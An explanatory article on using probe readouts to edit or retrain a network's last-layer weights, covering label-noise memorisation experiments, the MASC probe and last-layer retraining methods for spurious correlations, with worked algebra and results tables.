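# Editing a network's last-layer weights with what a probe finds: methods, guarantees and risks

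## What a last layer, a probe and a weight edit are

A *probe* is a classifier, much simpler than the neural network itself, that researchers fit to the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Fitting it leaves the network unchanged. A probe can give the right answer for an input that the network gets wrong. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes this mismatch in image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. Language models can show something similar. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work in which hidden states at some layers held the true answer although the model's final answer was false.

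If a probe can find the better answer, it may be possible to write the probe's readout into the network's weights, so that the network normally outputs that answer without the probe. The last layer is the obvious place to try, because it is the same kind of mathematical object as a linear probe.

### From the last hidden state to an answer

A classifier network turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an answer through a sequence of layers. The *last hidden state*, written h, is the vector of d numbers that the network computes just before its final matrix multiplication. Everything up to that point can be as complicated as one likes. The remaining step is short:

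z = Wh + b

The matrix W holds the *last-layer weights*, with one row for each possible answer and one column for each coordinate of h. The vector b adds a constant, the bias, to each score. The result z contains one score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax preserves their order, so the answer with the largest logit also has the highest probability.

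Changing W alone can change a network's answer. Suppose h = (2, 1), the biases are zero, and the rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 3) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "fox". The logits are 2, 3 and −1, so the answer is "dog". Shortening the "dog" row to (0, 1) changes the logits to 2, 1 and −1 and the answer to "cat", even though h is the same. Each logit, apart from its bias, is the length of a row times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. Here h is about 27 degrees from the "cat" row and about 63 degrees from the "dog" row, so "dog" had the larger logit at first only because its row was three times as long.

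In an image classifier, W has one row per class. One network in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) is a fully connected network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its last hidden state has 2,048 coordinates and there are ten digits, so W has 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 entries. With its ten biases, the last layer has 20,490 of the network's 5,433,994 parameters, or less than 0.4 percent. The paper calls W's entries the pre-softmax weights because W sits just before the softmax step.

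In a language model the possible answers are tokens, the words and word fragments from which the model builds text, and W is the *unembedding matrix*. It has far more rows than a classifier's matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give vocabulary sizes from about 50,000 tokens to over 250,000. In the models they describe, there is no separate bias, and a normalisation step rescales the hidden state just before the unembedding, so h in the formula above is the rescaled vector. The model repeats the calculation for each new token. Software may take the token with the largest logit or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, a change in the logits can alter the text even where the top token stays the same.

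### How a linear probe is fitted

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the hidden state at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier to the pairs of hidden state and label. In a *linear probe*, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, usually with a constant added. Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, uses the form softmax(Vh + c), where h is the hidden state and V and c are the probe's own weights and biases. Fitting means choosing V and c to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to an example's label. For a linear classifier this is a convex problem, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Fitting the probe does not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at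 many points in a model.

The probe and the last layer compute their answers in the same way. Both multiply a vector by a matrix, add constants and take the largest score. If the probe takes the last hidden state as its input and has the same classes in the same order as the network's output, its matrix V has the same shape as the last layer's matrix W, and an engineer can copy the probe over the last layer. The edited network then gives the probe's answers.

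A probe on an earlier layer may have a different number of columns from W. Even if the numbers match, its weights apply to a vector that the network transforms further before applying W. A probe whose scores involve squares or products of coordinates has no equivalent matrix. Many probes for language models have only one row, fitted, for example, to separate true statements from false ones. Such a probe gives a direction in the space of hidden states but does not determine which of the tens of thousands of token scores should change.

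Belrose and colleagues use the shared form in the opposite direction, to build a probe from the last layer. They keep the model's unembedding matrix and learn only a map from an earlier hidden state to the coordinates the last layer uses. The learned matrix is therefore only d × d, instead of having one row for every token in the vocabulary.

A last layer is already a linear classifier on h, usually trained with the same cross-entropy penalty as a linear probe. A probe fitted to the same examples and labels by the same rule would therefore reach much the same solution. To add anything useful, the probe must differ in its examples, labels or fitting rule. Its builder may have cleaner labels, or examples in which a misleading pattern is absent. The builder may also compute the weights by another rule, for instance by using each class's average hidden state as that class's row, with no gradient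 descent to minimise errors on the training labels.

### What "decodable" does and does not mean

Information is *decodable* from a hidden state if a probe can recover it, whether or not the network uses it. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, probing measures whether information is available in a representation, but not whether it is used causally. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) illustrates this with a problem from neuroscience called "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently flexible decoder could identify objects from the activity of a retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects, because the decoder might be doing the recognising itself.

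The probe's flexibility therefore matters, and a linear probe is the cautious choice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also describe a control, which is to fit a second probe of the same kind to randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If a probe does almost as well on random labels, its success is weak evidence of what the hidden states encode. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that an unsuccessful probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, since another probe might have found it.

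The same work distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the later layers of the network can use. In the middle of a network, the two may differ. At the last hidden state, with a linear probe, most of this difference disappears because only one linear step remains, and a last layer with suitable weights can compute whatever a linear probe can compute from h. The *existing* W may not do so, in which case an edit could make it.

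### Wrong labels and two kinds of accuracy

To study the gap under controlled conditions, Ketha and Ramaswamy damage the training labels on purpose. They go through the training set and, with probability p, replace each label with a random draw from all K classes. This probability is the *corruption degree*. It overstates the damage slightly, because the draw sometimes returns the original label. The expected share of labels that actually change is

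p − p/K

At p = 80% with ten classes, 80% − 8% = 72% of the labels are wrong, or about 43,200 in a training set of 60,000 images. The other 28% are right, 20% because the procedure didn't change them and 8% because it happened to assign the correct label.

Among images of the digit 3, about 28 percent still carry the label "3", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 8 percent. The true label is therefore still the most common one, even though most of the images are mislabeled. It loses this lead only at p = 100%, where every label is equally likely for every image.

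A *memorised model* is a network trained on such labels until it fits most or all of them, including the wrong ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy stop training when accuracy on the damaged labels reaches 99 or 100 percent, or after 500 passes through the data. They take the word "memorisation" from earlier work and acknowledge that the setting could equally be called learning under label noise. They then test the network on new images with true labels, so the training and test labels come from different distributions, whereas the usual test of generalisation draws training and test examples from the same one.

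This test gives two accuracies. Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) be m new inputs with their true labels. The network's own answer, ŷ(x), is the class with the largest logit, and q(x) is the answer of a probe applied to the network's hidden state for x. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

*Model generalisation* = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

*Latent generalisation* = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[q(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

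Model generalisation is the network's ordinary test accuracy. Latent generalisation is a probe's test accuracy, so it depends on the probe and the layer it is applied to. A high value at an early layer does not guarantee one at the last hidden state, which any replacement for W would have to use as its input.

The labels used to build the probe also matter. In their main setting, Ketha and Ramaswamy build the probe from the same damaged training labels that the network learned from, so any advantage the probe has cannot come from extra knowledge of the true labels. A probe built with corrected labels instead shows how well the hidden states would serve someone who obtained the right labels afterwards.

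Latent generalisation and model generalisation are the average accuracies of the probe and the network. The difference between them equals the share of inputs that only the probe gets right minus the share that only the network gets right, so it doesn't show how large each share is. Suppose that on 1,000 test images the probe corrects 300 of the network's errors but misclassifies 50 images that the network got right. Latent generalisation is then 25 percentage points higher than model generalisation. Copying the probe into the last layer would introduce the 50 new errors along with the 300 corrections.

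### Four responses to the gap

If a probe does better than the network's output, one option is to leave the network unchanged and run the probe alongside it. A person or another program then decides what to do when their outputs differ. This is the least invasive option and the easiest to reverse. However, the network's own output remains wrong, so every system that relies on that output also needs access to the hidden states and the probe.

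A second possibility is *steering*, which changes hidden states while the model runs and leaves the stored weights alone. In the simplest form an operator picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces the hidden state h with h + αv. Barez and colleagues mention the weight vector of a linear probe as one possible choice of v. Steering usually takes place at an intermediate layer, and the algebra suggests why. At the last hidden state the new logits would be

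W(h + αv) + b = z + αWv

The added term αWv does not depend on h, so a fixed steering vector at this point shifts the logits by the same amounts for every input, as a change to the biases would. It can make one answer more common overall, but it cannot push one image towards "cat" and another towards "dog". At an earlier layer, the same vector can have different effects on different inputs because nonlinear steps follow it.

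*Last-layer retraining* goes further and discards W. The engineer freezes the rest of the network and fits new last-layer weights on examples held out from the original training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, choose these examples so that a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, no longer predicts the label. They describe the fitting as "amounting to logistic regression", the standard method for fitting a linear classifier by cross-entropy. The new last layer is therefore a linear probe on h that stays in the network. The method requires suitable labelled data and a small further round of optimisation.

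The last response is a *weight edit*: a direct change to the stored weights, usually by a closed formula and without further training. If the edit adds a matrix ΔW to W, the new logits are

(W + ΔW)h + b = z + ΔWh

Here the added term depends on h, so one edit can move different inputs towards different answers. The edit can replace W completely, as in Ketha and Ramaswamy's 2026 paper, which substitutes a probe's class vectors for all the rows of W and sets the biases to zero. A much smaller change is a rank-one edit, ΔW = uvᵀ, where v is a direction in the space of hidden states and u lists how much each logit should move. It changes the logits by u multiplied by the dot product of v and h, so it has a strong effect on inputs whose hidden states point along v and none on those at right angles to it. Barez and colleagues describe ROME, a method for editing language models that applies a rank-one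 change to a layer inside the network instead of the last one.

Retraining and editing both produce a new W, and differ only in how the engineer arrives at its values and what data that takes. Unlike steering, both are permanent, because once someone saves the new weights, every copy of the model carries the change and no extra code has to run alongside it. The new W also multiplies the last hidden state of every input, including inputs that nobody had in mind when making the edit. A change in output on one of those inputs is a *side effect*. If a classifier reports only its top class, a side effect occurs when adding ΔWh to the logits changes which one is largest.

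## 2017–2025: Correct answers found inside networks trained on wrong labels

Neural networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Their Inception network still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78 percent on test images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with about a million training images in 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.20 percent. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, using the procedure that Ketha and Ramaswamy later adopted. At every share of random labels they tried, the networks fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and test accuracy fell steadily towards 10 percent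 as that share grew.

Wrong labels do their damage late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 to 80 percent random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then dropped as they fitted the wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that test accuracy in fully connected networks peaked between epochs 3 and 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. At epoch 5, with a noise level of 0.8, the networks gave the true label for 82.8 percent of the wrongly labelled training examples.

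According to Ketha and Ramaswamy, most researchers assumed that memorisation ruined the hidden states themselves. They cite Alain and Bengio, who wrote that probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless" in a situation where very large models fit random labels. In context, that remark addresses a narrower problem, that a probe could overfit when a layer has up to a few million features. Alain and Bengio recommend reducing the number of features. They did not test what the hidden states contain in a model that had memorised its labels.

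Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, did look inside. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, after shuffling some of the labels. At the end of training the early layers still grouped images by true class, even images with a wrong training label. The later layers had regrouped those images by the labels they carried in training. Stephenson and colleagues then reset one layer at a time to weights saved earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer gave a network more than 90 percent as accurate as the best one obtainable by early stopping, that is, by halting training at the peak. (Ketha and Ramaswamy's summary of this experiment has it the wrong way round, with the early layers as the ones to rewind.)

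The three linear layers at the end of VGG-16 kept their final weights throughout, so that network's existing last-layer weights could still produce good answers once they received better hidden states. Editing only the last layer may therefore miss some of the fault, which may lie in earlier layers.

Earlier work had already found useful features in networks trained on noisy or random labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, fitted linear models to the hidden states of such networks and got good predictions even where the networks' own test errors were large. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks were trained on random labels and then on a new task. The first stage sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the harm came from later layers that had become too specialised.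 In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on randomly altered copies of images fitted random labels perfectly, but nearest-neighbour probes still did well on their hidden states. Li and colleagues needed a small set of clean labels for their probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy asked whether a probe could work with only the corrupted labels used to train the network.

### How MASC works

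Their probe is the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier, or MASC. It represents each class by a subspace, a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin, and assigns a new input to the class whose subspace lies closest in angle to its hidden state. The steps are:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the hidden state at one chosen layer.
2. Group the hidden states by training label, wrong labels included. Add the negative of every hidden state to its group, so that the group's average is zero.
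3. Apply principal component analysis to each group. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the group varies most. Keep enough of them to account for 99 percent of the variance. They span the subspace for that class.
4. For a new input, project its hidden state h onto each class's subspace, which means finding the point in the subspace nearest to h. Measure the angle between h and that point.
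5. Choose the class with the smallest angle.

If the columns of the matrix U_c are the unit-length directions kept for class c, the angle θ_c satisfies

cos θ_c = ‖U_cᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

The length of h is the same for every class, so the smallest angle belongs to the class with the longest projection. Suppose h = (3, 4, 12), with length 13. One class's subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and another's is the line along the third. The projections have lengths 5 and 12, and the angles are about 67 and 23 degrees, so MASC chooses the second class.

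Fitting an ordinary linear probe minimises the number of errors on the training labels, but no step of MASC does. MASC is not linear, because ranking classes by angle is the same as ranking them by ‖U_cᵀh‖², which contains squares and products of the coordinates of h. Ketha and Ramaswamy point this out in their March 2026 paper, which introduces VeLPIC, a linear probe whose vectors, unlike MASC's subspaces, can go into the last layer.

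### What MASC recovered

Ketha and Ramaswamy first posted the MASC experiments in January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published them in 2026. The experiments cover eight pairings of network and dataset. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a fully connected network (MLP) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a small convolutional network (CNN) on both of those and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They trained AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet-18, the most modern of the four designs, on CIFAR-10. The corruption degrees ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20, with three training runs per setting. They left out dropout, batch normalisation and early stopping, which would have interfered with memorisation, so many of the networks start from lower accuracy than usual even with clean labels.

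At a corruption degree of 80 percent, MASC scored over 80 percent on new MNIST images at the later layers of the MLP, and the network itself scored 34 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, MASC reached about 75 percent at one layer of the CNN, against 25 percent for the network. Those are the rounded figures in the paper's text. The averages over three runs differ slightly:

| Network and data, 80% corruption | Network's accuracy (%) | MASC at its best layer (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
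|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 28.3 | 85.2 | 56.9 | 201% |
| MLP, MNIST | 32.1 | 83.4 | 51.3 | 160% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6 | 73.9 | 48.3 | 189% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 23.9 | 119% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 19.7 | 32.4 | 12.8 | 65% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 18.3 | 29.3 | 11.0 | 60% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 45% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14% |

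The paper's headline percentages are the relative gains in the last column, which can make a small improvement look large. For example, the 45 percent gain on CIFAR-100 is a rise in accuracy from 3.4 to 5.0 percent. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was larger at lower corruption degrees, such as 10.9 percentage points at 40 percent corruption.

MASC beat the network at one or more layers in every setting between 20 and 80 percent corruption except ResNet-18 at 20 percent. There, the network scored 67.39 percent and MASC scored 0.28 points lower. At 40 percent corruption, MASC beat ResNet-18 by 10.5 points.

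These comparisons use the layer where MASC had its highest test accuracy. Choosing the layer on the test set slightly inflates the probe's accuracy, which hardly matters for a gain of 50 points but could account for a gain of 0.1. The best layer also may not be the last hidden layer, which is the only one a last-layer edit can use. The MLP on MNIST is a favourable case because MASC also did well at its last hidden layer.

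On MNIST, the MLP at its early peak scored over 90 percent even at 80 percent corruption, so using a copy saved at that point would be better than using MASC. On CIFAR-100 at corruption degrees below 60 percent, MASC beat even the early-stopped AlexNet. The March 2026 paper reports both accuracies throughout training. For most of the networks, they rise together and peak early. The network's accuracy then falls steeply, while MASC's falls less at the best layers and levels off higher. This suggests that much of MASC's accuracy comes from what the network had learned by its peak, which the hidden states preserve better than the output does.

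### Other probes, and probes with the right labels

The result does not depend on MASC's geometry. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five other probes on the same hidden states: logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, and nearest class mean, which compares h with the average hidden state of each class. All five reached broadly similar test accuracies, and none was always best. On the CNNs, nearest class mean usually did best, even though it needed the least computation.

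On the MLP for MNIST and the CNN for Fashion-MNIST, MASC often did better with only one principal component per class than with the full subspaces, which kept 99 percent of the variance. This is encouraging for a last-layer edit, because W also has one row per class.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also rebuilt the MASC subspaces with the true training labels, without changing the network that had memorised the corrupted ones. The MLP trained on MNIST at 100 percent corruption had received no information about which digit was which, and its own test accuracy was at chance. MASC with true labels scored 95 percent on that MLP's last hidden layer. It scored 69 percent for Fashion-MNIST, at an earlier layer, and only 4 percent for CIFAR-100.

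The 95 percent score shows that the digits could still be told apart after the network memorised random labels. It does not show that the network had learned the right answers, since the probe supplied all the information about the labels. Some of the separation between digits may not come from training, because probes on untrained networks can also score well above chance. At corruption degrees below 100 percent, the probes built from damaged labels are better evidence of hidden generalisation.

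### Why averaging can cancel random labels

A probe built from labels that are 72 percent wrong can be right more than 80 percent of the time. A simple calculation for the nearest-class-mean probe shows how this can happen, though it is an illustration and not a proof from Ketha and Ramaswamy's papers.

Let there be K classes of equal size, let μ_c be the average hidden state of images that truly belong to class c, and let μ̄ be the average over all classes. Among the images labelled c after corruption, a share 1 − p + p/K truly belong to c, and each other class contributes a share p/K. The average hidden state of the images labelled c is therefore

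m_c = (1 − p)μ_c + pμ̄

The wrong labels have pulled every class average towards the same point, μ̄. Now score a new hidden state h by its dot product with each average:

m_c · h = (1 − p)(μ_c · h) + p(μ̄ · h)

The last term and the factor 1 − p are the same for every class, and 1 − p is positive as long as p is below 100 percent, so the ranking is the same as it would be with clean labels. For example, clean scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes become 3.4, 3.0 and 2.6 at p = 80 percent.

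The gaps between the scores have shrunk to a fifth of their clean size. Each class average also contains random error, which shrinks as the number of images per class grows. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500. This may partly explain why the probes built from damaged labels helped AlexNet so little at 80 percent corruption. It cannot be the full explanation, because MASC with true labels reached only about 15 percent on CIFAR-100 at that level of corruption.

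Stephenson and colleagues use a similar cancellation to explain the early peak in test accuracy. Near the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability. For each label, the part of the last layer's gradient that depends on the labels is then the average difference between the hidden states of images with that label and the overall mean. For randomly labelled images, these differences largely cancel. Correctly labelled images share features, so their differences add up and dominate the first updates. By the last phase of training, both kinds of image contribute about equally to the gradient.

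The calculation rests on an assumption: the hidden states must not depend on the corrupted labels. An image of a 3 with the wrong label "7" must have the same hidden state, on average, as an image of a 3 with the right label. This is true of an untrained network, or of one trained on other data. Memorisation breaks it, because the network can fit the wrong label by moving that image's hidden state towards those of other images labelled "7". If these movements shift the average for label c by δ_c, the difference between the scores of two classes a and b becomes

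(1 − p)(μ_a − μ_b) · h + (δ_a − δ_b) · h

The probe's preference between the two classes flips when the second term is larger in magnitude than the first and has the opposite sign. Heavy corruption makes this easier because it shrinks the first term. A probe built from wrong labels can therefore work, but only an experiment can show whether it does in a given memorised model.

### A first attempt to transfer the better answers

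Ketha and Ramaswamy first tried to transfer MASC's answers to the network by changing its training labels. They used a fifth of the test set to find the layer where MASC did best, relabelled the whole training set with MASC's predictions from that layer, and continued training the memorised network on the new labels for up to 30 epochs. They used the same fifth to decide when to stop and the rest of the test set to measure the result. The probe used only corrupted labels, but choosing the layer and the stopping point required clean ones.

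Test accuracy improved, in some cases considerably, for the MLP on MNIST and for the CNN on all three of its datasets, especially when the corruption degree was high but below 100 percent. For the CNN on MNIST at 80 percent corruption, relabelling corrected 72 percent of the wrong labels and made 2.5 percent of the right ones wrong. The gains were small for the MLP on CIFAR-10 and for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where relabelling left almost as many wrong labels as before.

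The worst case was AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 20 percent corruption, where test accuracy fell. Of the 100,000 training images, about 19,900 had wrong labels and 80,100 had right ones. MASC corrected 5.94 percent of the wrong labels (about 1,200) and changed 24.46 percent of the right ones (about 19,600) to wrong ones. Relabelling therefore nearly doubled the number of wrong labels. Yet the same MASC classifier was 2.7 points more accurate than the network on new images.

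A probe can evidently be better than the network on new images and still be a poor guide to the training images. The contrast is sharper for the MLP on MNIST at 80 percent corruption, where MASC was right on about 83 percent of new images but corrected only 7.75 percent of the wrong training labels. It would explain this if the hidden states depend on the training labels. When memorisation has moved a training image's hidden state towards its wrong label, a probe on that state is likely to repeat the error, whereas the network has no memorised label for a new image.

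For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at higher corruption degrees, relabelling also increased the number of wrong labels, but the retrained networks did slightly better on the test set. Ketha and Ramaswamy do not explain this improvement, which shows that the number of correct labels is not the only factor. They found that networks retrained on MASC's labels generally did no better than MASC itself. Relabelling with a probe built from true labels usually worked much better, but anyone who has the true training labels could train on those instead.

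### Memorised errors in transformers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial tasks, adding four-digit numbers and answering questions that chain two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" About 5 percent of the training answers were wrong. As with the image classifiers, the models learned the correct rule before they memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000 the addition model gave the right sum for nearly all the wrongly labelled training problems, but after step 5,000 it began to give the memorised wrong answers instead.

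The right answers remained in the hidden states. Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the sum using the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. For the memorised problems, the lens gave the correct digit about 50 percent of the time at layer 2 and the memorised wrong digit about 10 percent of the time. At layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 percent. On the two-fact questions, a linear probe at layer 5 of 8 identified the right person more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

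Memorisation also relied on the correct reasoning. To answer the question about Adam, a model first has to identify Adam's mentor. When Du and colleagues removed the linearly decodable information about the mentor from the hidden states, the model also became worse at producing its memorised wrong answers, which in principle do not require the mentor. In the addition model, memorisation worked through small changes to existing neurons. One neuron that normally responded to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 responded much more weakly to the single problem 3536 + 4028, for which the model had memorised 6108 instead of 7564. Restoring the upper-layer neurons' earlier activity removed most of the memorisation and left performance on new problems largely intact. Rewinding a late layer had a similar effect in Stephenson and colleagues' work.

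Unlike Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks, the transformers answered new problems almost perfectly because so few of their training labels were wrong. This left no gap between model and latent generalisation to close. The hidden correct answers were for training problems whose wrong labels the models had memorised. Du and colleagues acknowledge that more wrong labels would eventually destroy generalisation, and that larger or pretrained models may behave differently.

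The experiments also don't show whether editing the unembedding matrix could make the model output the correct sums. The logit lens found those sums in hidden states before the last layer's output. At the last hidden state, the lens is the same calculation as the model's output, so its score of about 0 percent there only confirms that the model gives the memorised answer. A different linear probe might still find the correct answer there.

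## 2022–2025: Retraining the last layer on held-out data

A network can give wrong answers even when all its training labels are right. One cause is a *spurious correlation*, in which a cue irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph, usually accompanies the right answer in the training data. The network's output then depends heavily on that cue, although its last hidden state may also encode the relevant features. Since 2022, researchers have improved many such networks by last-layer retraining.

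### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto pictures of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers. Each combination of bird type and background is a group. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, report that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 percent of these images and wrong on every image in the two smallest groups.

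Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group. If group g has n_g test images, it is

min over g of (1/n_g) Σ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) = yᵢ], summing over the images in g

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the training data, was 98.1 percent, but its accuracy on the worst group was 74.9 percent.

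Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey tested whether such networks had learned to recognise the birds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. For a network trained without any images from the two small groups, it rose from 38.4 to 94 percent. Training only on birds against grey gave 95.5 percent, so the networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as they could have. However, all of them started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied many of the features.

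A harder test used images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a second picture in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom picture, but in some training sets the top digit also predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on those sets scored 0 percent on the worst group. A linear probe could still recover the right answer from their hidden states when the bottom picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It did much worse when the bottom picture was a car or a truck, which is far harder to recognise than a digit.

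### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this probe into a repair, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with both class and group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
3. Run these examples through the network and record the last hidden states.
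4. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the recorded states by logistic regression. Add a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten different random samples and average the resulting weights.

On these balanced examples, putting weight on background features no longer reduces the error. The smallest held-out group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so the balanced set has 532. A ResNet-50's last hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, almost four per image, and the penalty limits the resulting overfitting. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

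The method was also tested on three other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the network classifies as blond or not blond. Few of the blond people are men, so gender is a misleading cue. In MultiNLI, the network classifies how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it identifies toxic comments, and the misleading cue is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

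| Dataset | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, which trains the entire network to reduce its loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO scored 91.4, 88.9, 77.7 and 69.9 percent on the four datasets. After retraining, average accuracy fell on all four datasets, by about four points on three of them. The averages give most weight to the large groups, where the misleading cue usually points to the right answer.

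Retraining on examples the network had already seen worked less well than retraining on held-out ones. This is probably because the network fits its training examples almost perfectly, including those from the small groups, so their hidden states are poor predictors of its mistakes on new images. Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes had a similar problem with memorised training images.

### Retraining with fewer group labels

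Group labels are expensive, and often nobody knows in advance what the misleading cue is. LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried balancing the held-out data by class alone, for example by drawing blond and non-blond people equally often regardless of gender. Their worst-group accuracies were:

| Held-out data | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
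| Not balanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Balanced by group | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

(The CivilComments figures are higher than those of Kirichenko and colleagues partly because this version of the test has four groups instead of sixteen overlapping ones.)

Class balancing was nearly as good as group balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence, because in that dataset's held-out images each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and on water. Class balancing made no difference on MultiNLI, where the classes are already the same size.

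In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95 percent of the data and retrained its last layer on the other 5 percent, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four datasets, this beat class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 percent. They called the gain a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or labels, and said they could not explain it.

Automatic feature reweighting, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses the network's own mistakes in place of group labels. An engineer trains the network on 80 percent of the training data and retrains the last layer on the remaining 20 percent, giving example i the weight

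μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, and β(y) is one divided by the number of retraining examples in class y. γ controls how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. At γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. At γ = 4.4, an example whose correct class got a probability of 10 percent counts about 42 times as much as one from the same class that got 95 percent. On Waterbirds, that value of γ gave the four groups 23, 15, 31 and 31 percent of the total weight. The largest group has 73 percent of the training images and the smallest about 1 percent.

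The new last layer W then minimises

Σᵢ μᵢℓᵢ(W) + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy on example i, W₀ is the original last layer and λ controls how far W may move from it. The second term protects accuracy on the large groups and limits overfitting. Once the hidden states are stored, the fitting often takes less than a minute.

Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4 percent on Waterbirds and 73.4 percent on MultiNLI, close to deep feature reweighting. It rose from 4.4 to 56.0 percent in a test on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was the misleading cue. On CelebA it reached only 82.0 percent. The group with the second-lowest accuracy there is 14 times as large as the worst one and receives much of the extra weight. Retraining with weights based on true group labels reached up to 86 percent. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the best possible weights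 from the original predictions and class labels, but even this network could not balance the CelebA groups.

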